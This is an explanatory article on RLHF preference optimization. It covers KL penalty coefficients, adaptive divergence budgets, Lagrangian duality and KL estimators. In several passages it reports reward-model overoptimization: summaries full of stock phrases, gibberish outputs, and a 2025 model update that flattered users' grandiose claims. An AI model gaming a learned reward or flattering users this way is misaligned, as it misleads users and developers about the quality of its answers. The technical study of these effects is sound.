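# Adaptive constraint methods for setting divergence budgets in preference optimization

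## Preference training and the coefficient that limits drift

Preference optimization is the training stage that adjusts a language model to fit people's judgments of its answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because a model that moves too far tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty coefficient (β) sets the weight of this penalty, and developers mostly find it by trial and error. With adaptive constraint methods, the developer instead sets a divergence budget (δ), the largest movement that training may produce, and a feedback rule raises or lowers β during training to keep the model within that budget.

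### How comparisons become a reward

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimize the first model against the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to train its InstructGPT models. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in another set of 33,000. The researchers used these rankings to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 31,000 prompts. PPO samples answers from the model and shifts the model's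 probabilities toward those with high rewards.

No labeler supplies the reward itself. The training data are pairs of responses, and the loss on one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeler preferred, y_l the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Minimizing this loss turns the difference between two rewards into an estimate of the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, a gap of 2 to 88%. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged, and the InstructGPT team used that freedom to set the average reward of the human-written answers to zero.

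The learned reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and some of its error comes from the labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, but the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. On the Reddit task, labelers preferred the copies to human-written summaries 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy.

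The reward model adds errors of its own, because it has to generalize from a small and narrow sample of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers made small edits that improved existing summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. That model was biased toward longer summaries. Reinforcement learning searches for high-reward responses, so it will find responses that the reward model overrates.

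### Measuring drift

The usual safeguard is to measure how far the model has moved and to charge for it. In this setting the policy (π) is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy (π_ref) is the fixed starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence between them is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over the policy's own responses:

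KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. The direction used in RLHF most heavily penalizes responses that the policy favors and the reference policy makes unlikely.

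The divergence between the policy and the reference model can't be computed exactly, because that would require summing over every response a language model might give. The standard shortcut, which Lambert describes in *Regularization*, is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and use the difference as an estimate.

### The penalized objective

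Training then maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose the first response in the example has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. The reference policy then has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, while the trained policy has an expected reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.37β. After the penalty, the trained policy scores 0.86 when β is 0.1, well above the reference policy's 0.5. Its score falls to 0.53 when β is 1, which is only slightly better than the reference policy, and to 0.16 when β is 2, which is worse.

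Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, discouraging the policy from putting all its probability on a few outputs, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a passage was and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

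The penalty on drift does not correct a wrong reward. In one run, a coding error reversed the reward but left in place the penalty that kept the model's output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent prose.

### Too small and too large

Overoptimization is the point in training after which true quality falls as the learned reward rises. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality.

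The summarization researchers produced the effect deliberately by training policies at a range of β values against an early reward model and asking labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization helped, but with more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. Samples from a policy that had drifted to a KL of 250 show what the reward model favored. Whether the post was about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, the summary typically accused someone of acting "stubbornly", used a set of stock phrases and ended with a plea such as "pls halp". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

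When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 models for positive sentiment with no divergence penalty, the models wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". *SALSA* (2024) includes a gibberish response from a PPO run with β at 0.01, in a setup where 0.2 worked best. That is a single sample, but it is consistent with the GPT-2 result.

Overoptimized text can also be readable. Lambert mentions verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which validated users' most grandiose claims about themselves. Preference data that overweights supportiveness can reinforce such flattery, and a KL penalty would only slow the drift toward it.

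If the coefficient is too large, the model gains little from training. In InstructGPT, human ratings were poor at β values of both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. A separate sweep on the 1.3-billion-parameter model used the original pretrained model as the reference and raised β to 2, a hundred times the default. The reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply, and the model still did not recover the scores it had lost on public language benchmarks through RLHF. In SALSA, a method that replaces the reference policy with an average of two fine-tuned models, responses shrank toward nothing at high β because an empty response has a divergence of zero.

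### Why a good β rarely transfers

β has units. Reward minus β times nats is only meaningful if β is in reward per nat, which makes it an exchange rate between two quantities, one of which has no natural scale. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective shows the dependence directly:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best policy depends on the reward and the coefficient β only through their ratio. In the two-response example with β at 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73 and diverges from the reference by 0.11 nats. Doubling both rewards raises the probability to 0.88 and triples the divergence to 0.33 nats, even though β and the ranking of the responses stay the same.

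Such rescaling happens easily. A reward model that separates the same pairs with more confidence produces wider gaps between rewards, and a reward from another source may be on a different scale. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), which uses a negative mean squared error of large magnitude as its reward, tested coefficients of 5, 50 and 500. These are much larger than InstructGPT's 0.01, but whether they penalize drift more strongly depends on the scale of the rewards.

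Normalizing the reward is only a partial remedy. Ziegler and colleagues scaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, but still used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Llama 2* (2023) whitened the reward scores (shifted and rescaled them to a standard spread), partly to balance them properly against the KL term, but still set β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Drift depends on how much reward the model can gain per nat of KL divergence, which can differ even when rewards have equal variance at the starting point.

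Other changes also affect how much divergence a given β produces. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that a fixed coefficient yields different divergences at different model sizes, which made their models hard to compare. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also concluded that the divergence a run uses varies with scale, after a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably under a KL penalty with very little divergence. Changing the reference policy matters too. SALSA's developers started β at 0.2 for ordinary PPO and at 0.01 with their averaged reference. Even when only the random seed changed, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes got quite different divergences from the same β.

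The reward can also change size within a single run. *GuirlVG* (2025), a study of models that learn to locate elements on a screen, multiplied β by the current reward as a fraction of its maximum. This beat the best fixed β found by 1.8%, though on one kind of task.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It did not normalize rewards and used reward models with very different output ranges, yet found its PPO runs quite robust to the variation, plausibly because short runs stop before β has had its full effect. The formula above describes a policy at the end of optimization, whereas Ziegler and colleagues found their policies still well short of the best achievable reward after two million samples. In a run that ends early, the learning rate and the number of steps limit drift along with β.

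Choosing β involves both deciding how much drift to allow and finding the coefficient that produces it. In the same PPO experiments, the researchers got better results with 70-billion-parameter reward models by lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325. They related this to earlier findings that better reward models are harder to overoptimize. The preferred amount of drift had changed, so a rule that reproduced the old divergence exactly would have limited the policy too much.

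### Fixing the drift instead

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses the formula for the optimal policy to eliminate the explicit reward and trains on preference pairs with a supervised loss, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The DPO loss also contains a β, but that β does not cap the measured divergence.

In RLHF, a penalty on KL to a reference policy remained the most popular safeguard in 2026, according to Lambert, but many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents now omit it. One reason, Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, is that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. Setting β well therefore matters most where the reward comes from human preferences.

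A divergence budget is measured in nats, so it doesn't change when the reward is rescaled. Such budgets are as old as RLHF on language models. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted β toward a target divergence. Practitioners later returned to small fixed coefficients, which is odd if the controller had made tuning unnecessary. If the designer sets the permitted drift and a feedback rule finds β, does the tuning disappear, get easier, or move to other settings, such as the size of the budget and the speed of the rule?

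## The constrained problem and the price it implies

Under a divergence budget, the developer fixes δ and β becomes the unknown. The constrained problem is to find the policy π that maximizes

E_x E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ]  subject to  E_x[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ] ≤ δ

Here E_x is an average over prompts, so the policy may drift further than δ on some prompts if it drifts less on others.

### From a limit to a price

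A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on breaking the constraint. This price is the Lagrange multiplier (λ), and with a KL budget it is the penalty coefficient β itself. The Lagrangian combines the objective with the priced constraint:

L(π, β) = E_x E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · ( E_x[ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] − δ ),  β ≥ 0

For any fixed β, the term βδ is a constant, so the policy that maximizes L also maximizes the ordinary penalized objective. To derive that policy, define

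Z_β(x) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z_β(x)

The exponential raises the probability of high-reward responses, and dividing by Z_β(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π_β into the penalized objective for a single prompt gives

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z_β(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this rearrangement and notes that the objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, all with the same β.

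*From Approximation to Emergence* derives the same formula by calculus and notes that if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does π_β, whatever the reward. Neural language models rarely assign exact zeros, but they assign some responses extremely small probabilities, and making one of those responses probable requires a large divergence from the reference policy.

### Finding the coefficient

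Putting π_β back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of β alone, called the dual function:

g(β) = βδ + β · E_x[ log Z_β(x) ]

For every positive β, g(β) is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy within the budget. Such a policy has a divergence of at most δ, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its expected reward, and g(β) is the largest value the Lagrangian can take. The best β minimizes g, which makes this bound as tight as possible.

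The slope of g shows which way to move. Differentiating β log Z_β(x) gives log Z_β(x) − E_{π_β}[r]/β. The log-ratio of π_β to π_ref is r/β − log Z_β(x), so that expression is the divergence of π_β with its sign reversed. Therefore

g′(β) = δ − KL(β)

where KL(β) is the average divergence of π_β from the reference policy. If the divergence is over budget, the slope is negative and the minimum lies at a higher β. If it is under budget, the minimum lies at a lower β. A developer needs only the measured divergence to know the direction, and the feedback rules that adjust β during training are built on this fact.

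The search has a single answer because divergence falls steadily as β rises:

dKL/dβ = −E_x[ Var_{π_β}(r) ] / β³

Var(r) is the variance of the reward across the policy's own responses to one prompt. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the divergence grows at the rate t · Var(r) with respect to t = 1/β, and the chain rule then gives the formula above. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) has a matching proof for policies that choose actions by their estimated value. Unless all the reference policy's possible responses to each prompt earn the same reward, the derivative is strictly negative, so the divergence can equal δ at only one β.

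As a rough approximation, suppose that rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Then the variance stays at s² as β changes, and the divergence is s²/(2β²), so halving β quadruples the divergence. A budget of δ requires β = s/√(2δ), which is proportional to the spread of the rewards. Real rewards have an upper limit, so the approximation fails far from the reference policy.

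### Two responses and a budget of 0.1 nats

Take the earlier prompt with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, and set a budget of 0.1 nats.

| β | Probability of the better response | KL (nats) | Slope of g | g(β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | −0.23 | 0.767 |
| 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.762 |

At a β of 0.5 the policy exceeds the divergence budget, and at 2 it leaves most of the budget unused. The minimum of g is at a β of about 1.06, where the better response has a probability of about 0.72. The expected reward there is also 0.72, which equals g(β), so the upper bound is exact.

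If both rewards are multiplied by ten, the optimal policy under the same budget still gives the better response a probability of 0.72, but β has to rise from 1.06 to about 10.6. If β stays at 1.06, the better response gets more than 99.9% of the probability and the divergence rises to about 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy.

The same holds for any prompt and any positive scale factor, because the policy depends on reward and β only through r/β. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect either, since the constant cancels when Z_β(x) normalizes the probabilities. But if a new reward model changes the shape of the reward, for example by widening the gaps between good answers more than the gaps between bad ones, the same budget will lead to a different policy.

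The multiplier is the marginal gain in expected reward per nat of budget. In the example, raising δ from 0.10 to 0.11 lifts the expected reward by about 0.0103. This is slightly less than 0.01 times the starting multiplier of 1.06, because the multiplier falls as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.33 nats, it is down to 0.5. These gains are in learned reward, so a high multiplier doesn't mean that more drift would improve the answers.

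### Budgets that bind and budgets that don't

If some policy outside the divergence budget earns more reward than every policy within it, the best policy within the budget uses all of it. Any policy that is under budget and earns less than the maximum reward can be improved by mixing in a small share of a higher-reward policy. The expected reward rises in proportion to that share, while the divergence changes only slightly, so a small enough share stays within the budget.

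In practice, this makes δ a target as well as a ceiling. If a developer sets a generous limit as a precaution, the policy will drift all the way to it, even if the last few nats of divergence come entirely from exploiting errors in the reward model, because the constrained problem does not distinguish those nats from useful ones.

A budget is inactive when the reward-maximizing policy already satisfies it. In the two-response example, always giving the better answer produces a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a budget of 1 nat has no effect and its price is zero. Language models can diverge much further from the reference policy. If the highest-scoring response to a prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference policy, always producing it gives a divergence of 92 nats, so a budget of a few nats will bind at the optimum.

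A training run may still end well short of that optimum. If its divergence stays under budget throughout, a feedback rule will keep lowering β toward zero, so the run amounts to nearly unpenalized training with early stopping.

### One average or a limit for each prompt

An average budget has one multiplier, so every prompt gets the same β, but the divergence is larger on prompts where it raises reward more. Suppose a second prompt also has two equally likely responses, but with rewards of 0.2 and 0. With an average budget of 0.1 nats across the two prompts, β is about 0.73, and the divergence is about 0.19 nats on the first prompt and about 0.009 on the second.

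Limiting each prompt to 0.1 nats would instead require two coefficients, 1.06 for the first prompt and 0.21 for the second. Both policies would give the better response a probability of 0.72, and the average reward would be 0.43, compared with 0.46 under the shared budget. The shared budget must do at least as well on learned reward, since it allows every policy that the separate limits allow. But if the reward model exaggerates the differences between responses on one prompt, that prompt can account for most of the divergence while the average looks normal.

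Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, studied the version with a limit for each prompt. They proved that the solution is unique and has the same exponential form, with its strength set so that the divergence on that prompt equals the limit. They also proved that, in this notation, if a policy meets the limit and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the optimal policy π_β is at most ε/β. Any training method that gets close to the best reward under the limit therefore produces a policy close to π_β.

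Some training recipes already use many coefficients but do not solve for them from a budget. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varies the KL coefficient with problem difficulty when training models to reason about images and text, and lowers it further where the model remains uncertain over several tokens. Adding this scheme to a standard reinforcement learning baseline raised average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.7%. The gain is small, and the scheme requires setting a coefficient for each difficulty level and a discount for the uncertain stretches.

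### Relative entropy policy search

Robotics researchers were solving for the multiplier well before anyone applied RLHF to language models. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, maximized expected reward subject to a limit ε on relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. Their concern was that a policy which chases the best results in a small sample discards what earlier experience had shown. The solution multiplies the old probability of each action by an exponential, as π_β does, and a temperature η takes the place of β. In each update the algorithm finds η by minimizing

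ηε + η log E[ exp( advantage/η ) ]

where the average is over the observed data and the advantage is how much better an action turned out than the current value estimate predicted. Robot actions affect which situations come next, so the algorithm has to estimate those values at the same time. It also limits the change in how often the robot visits each situation. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, which is why the average over prompts stays outside the logarithm in g(β).

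Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, used a form even closer to the language model problem. They limited the KL divergence averaged over sampled situations, which gave them one temperature for all situations and a dual with the average outside the logarithm. A few gradient steps on η per batch were enough. They tested the algorithm on 31 simulated control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. This is some evidence that a limit transfers better than a coefficient, but the algorithm had several other stabilizing parts, so the result can't be credited to the KL limit alone.

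Both methods measure divergence from the policy of the previous update, so they limit the size of each step rather than the total distance from a fixed reference policy, as a divergence budget does. Under these methods, a robot's policy may be very far from where it began after a hundred small steps, which is usually what its designers want.

Users still had to choose the limit. Peters and colleagues wrote that its size depends on the problem and on the number of samples, and that too large a value can destroy the policy. The limit also did not protect against a poor starting policy. In a simulated table tennis task, where the algorithm learned to choose among prepared strokes, an initial policy with a success rate of about 24% could stall at around 39%, while better starting policies reached up to 59%.

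### When a penalty and a constraint are equivalent

If a budget corresponds to exactly one β, a developer who knew that β could use it as a fixed penalty coefficient and get the same policy. This equivalence is a theorem when the policy can be any probability distribution. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities and KL divergence is convex in them, so every local optimum is also a global one. The theorem also requires that some policy have a divergence strictly below the budget. The reference policy meets this requirement for any positive budget, because its divergence from itself is zero.

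*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved more generally that the dual bound is exact for reinforcement learning with limits on accumulated rewards, when optimizing over all policies. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proved a version for language models under constraints. It also notes that an arbitrary fixed multiplier may not lead to the constrained optimum, so the equivalence is of little use until the right value is found.

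Training, however, adjusts the parameters of a network, and a network can't represent every distribution. Suppose a very limited model could represent only three policies, with divergences of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 nats and expected rewards of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.85. A budget of 0.1 nats selects the middle policy, but no fixed penalty β does, because the middle policy beats the first only if β is below 0.5 and beats the third only if β is above 1.5. On a plot of reward against divergence, the middle policy lies below the line joining the other two, and a fixed penalty can never select such a point.

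How much this matters for large models depends on how closely they can approximate an arbitrary distribution. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) bounded the gap between the constrained problem and its dual for a language model that writes database queries. The gap is at most the approximation error multiplied by a factor that grows with the multipliers, so the guarantee weakens as satisfying the constraints sacrifices more of the objective. They constrained properties such as format and length, but kept the KL term as a penalty with a fixed β. They also assumed an approximation error rather than measuring one.

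Opinions differ on how safe that assumption is. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) accepts that exact duality may fail for network parameters but considers modern models expressive enough to come close. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) warns that even a large network may be unable to reach the exact optimum. Even if a model can represent π_β, training still has to find it by gradient steps on noisy samples.

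### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general argument for constraints in deep learning. They hold that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, because the penalized problem may have a different solution from the constrained one, the coefficient takes a lot of work to tune, and the requirement is no longer explicit. Others can check a stated limit, but when a developer relaxes the requirement by lowering a coefficient, the change looks like routine tuning.

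Their example of the first problem has one variable. The goal is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit between 0 and 1. Cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the objective to cos(x) + c · sin(x). The minimum is then at π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit because sin(x) is 1 there, and at 0 for any c above 1, which is far inside the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible. When c is exactly 1, the two endpoints tie. No coefficient gives the right answer, including the true Lagrange multiplier.

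An adaptive multiplier solved the problem at all eight limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only with a damped update rule. With the basic update, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end.

The second experiment measures how many training runs it takes to tune a penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, aiming to keep at most half of its weights active. They searched for the coefficient by bisection, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Coefficients of 0.001 and 1 left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, and the next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. The search took seven full training runs, whereas earlier work had shown that a constrained method could meet such a target in one. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so this experiment shows little sign of the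 performance loss that they attribute to overshooting the target.

For the third, they trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes, which set how quickly the multiplier responds to a violation. None of the coefficients brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 values reached the target. The five smallest failed because the multiplier changed too slowly to get there before training ended. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty coefficient that came closest to it.

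Ramirez and colleagues say that a finer search might well find a penalty coefficient that works. The successful constrained runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, between the neighboring grid values of 1 and 2.15. The sweep does show that a coefficient had to be nearly right, while every step size from about 0.002 to 100 was good enough. The constrained runs took about 5% longer than the penalized ones in this experiment and under 2% longer in the digit experiment.

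Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when small batches give noisy measurements of the constraint. The remedies add hyperparameters, and a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. They also accept that moderately tuning a penalty is often enough, and that a penalty may be the better choice for soft preferences, regularizers and proxy quantities with no clear threshold.

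KL divergence in preference training fits that last description fairly well, because no set number of nats separates an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. The argument from non-negotiable requirements is therefore weak here, except where a developer has promised a specific limit. The argument from tuning applies more directly. But the evidence that a wide range of step sizes works comes from a linear classifier trained on all of its data at every step, whereas a language model's divergence has to be estimated from a sample of its responses, which adds noise.

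## What the divergence number measures and what it misses

A feedback rule controls a divergence estimate that the training code computes from a batch of sampled responses. The estimate can be noisy or biased, and two runs with the same estimate can have drifted by very different amounts. Even an exact value would not measure everything a developer would want to limit.

### Three estimators

For a response that the policy has just produced, let r = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates that use only this ratio:

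k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

k1 is the plain log-ratio. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but it is negative for any response more likely under the reference policy than under the policy, so large positive and negative values have to cancel. k2 is never negative and usually varies less, but its average only approximates the KL divergence. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This doesn't change the mean, because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples, and k3 is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

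Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Averaging 256 values would reduce the typical error to about 125% of the true divergence with k1 and 9% with k3. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true divergence for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, but the bias of k2 rose from 0.2% to 25%.

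In the earlier two-response example, where the policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference policy gives each 0.5, the estimators have these values:

| Estimator | First response | Second response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Here k3 is no less noisy than k1, because r becomes large when the policy gives very little probability to a response that the reference policy still favors. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the simple sample average can even be negative, and uses Rao–Blackwellization to reduce the noise. At each position in a response, the code averages the log-ratio over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. This leaves the mean unchanged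 and can't increase the variance.

All of this assumes that the samples come from the policy being measured, but training code often reuses a batch for several updates or generates responses with a slightly older copy of the model. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 then remains nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Suppose the policy in the example still gave the first response a probability of 0.7 when it produced the batch. The average of k3 would be 0.82 and the average of k1 would be −0.07, while the true divergence is 0.37. A rule using k1 with a budget of 0.3 nats would then lower β when it should raise it, and a rule using k3 with a budget of 0.5 nats would make the opposite mistake.

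### In the reward or in the loss

An estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. When the penalty is part of the reward, the training code treats it as a fixed score for each sample and shifts probability away from samples with high penalties. When the penalty is part of the loss, the code differentiates the estimator itself and ignores how the policy affects which samples appear. The true gradient is the sum of the gradients from these two methods.

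In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out what each choice leaves out, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the reward, the gradient is correct on average and training was stable. With k1 in the loss, the average gradient of the penalty is zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. Some of those runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a penalty. A feedback rule would make this worse by raising β once the divergence passed the budget. That would add noise but no restraint, so the rule would raise β again.

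Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested. The two-response example shows why. The penalty is 2.39 for the second response and only 0.14 for the first, so the policy learns to avoid the second response, which it already gives too rarely, and moves further from the reference policy. With k1, the first response gets a penalty of 0.59 and the second gets a bonus of 1.61, which moves the policy back toward the reference.

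The remaining combination, k3 in the loss, became popular through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. It was stable in these experiments, although its gradient is that of the token-level KL divergence in the opposite direction. Models trained with k1 in the reward still did better. At a β of 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. Llama's was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

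These runs used a program to check answers, so they are evidence about stability and accuracy but not about overoptimization of a learned reward. They still matter for budgets because, with k3 in the loss, the penalty acts on one divergence while the feedback rule usually measures another, so β is no longer the Lagrange multiplier for the budget.

When the samples came from an older copy of the policy, none of the four combinations gave an unbiased gradient. But k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable in cases where it became unstable without a penalty.

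### Clipped log-ratios

A few responses have extreme log-ratios, so some training code clips each log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyzed this clipping for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. A lower τ reduces sampling noise but biases the estimate, and sampling more responses does not remove that bias.

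Clipping can stop a budget from working at all, because an average of values clipped at τ can't exceed τ. If τ is 5 and the budget is 10 nats per response, the measured divergence will always be under budget, so a feedback rule will keep lowering β.

The same analysis distinguishes between noise from having few prompts and noise from having few responses per prompt. More responses to the same prompts reduce only the second. With 1,024 responses in total, the bound on sampling error is about 2.5 times tighter for 1,024 prompts with one response each than for 64 prompts with 16 responses each. This is a worst-case bound on the whole penalized objective, so the gain in measuring KL alone may differ.

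### Tokens, responses and direction

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. An average of 0.15 nats per token over 200 tokens is 30 nats per response (about 43 bits if the code uses base-2 logarithms). A developer who copies 0.15 from a per-token log into a controller that measures whole responses makes the budget 200 times too small.

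A per-response budget also discourages long answers. A limit of 30 nats per response allows a 600-token answer an average of only 0.05 nats per token, whereas a limit of 0.15 nats per token would allow it 90 nats in total.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. RLHF usually uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses. If a policy drops responses that make up a tenth of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, but its forward KL is infinite. A reverse KL budget therefore only weakly limits what the policy may stop doing. Lambert cites an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost, with an R² of 0.96.

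### Which policy the drift is measured from

Like the robotics methods described earlier, some language model training methods limit divergence from the policy as it was before the latest update, rather than from the fixed reference policy. A third option is to measure divergence from the copy of the policy that generated the samples, which shows how far the policy has moved since it generated its training data.

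*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a memory-saving training method from NVIDIA, uses a divergence budget for each update. Before applying an update, the code predicts the average KL divergence per token between the current policy and the updated one. Predicted KL grows with the square of the step size, so if an update would use four times the budget, the code halves the step size. In the main experiments, the budget started at 0.0002 nats per token and fell to 0.00002.

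How far such steps move the policy from its starting point depends on their directions, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. A hundred updates of 0.0002 nats per token each would add up to about 0.02 nats per token if their directions were unrelated, but about 2 if they all went the same way.

Many training recipes limit both kinds of drift. PPO clips changes relative to the current policy, while a KL penalty keeps the model near the starting policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the region satisfying both limits shrinks as the policy moves away from its start. They instead split the penalty, with weight α on divergence from the starting policy and 1 − α on divergence from the current one. This is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a blend of the two policies.

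In a test on helpfulness prompts, this change to PPO raised the average reward from 9.07 to 9.52, and a language model acting as judge preferred the new responses 58.5% of the time. But the blend changes with the policy, so if training continued until the policy stopped changing, the result would be the same as under an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of α · β. The second term therefore affects only the path to the final policy. Part of the gain could come from the weaker penalty, although the split penalty also earned more reward at the same divergence from the starting model.

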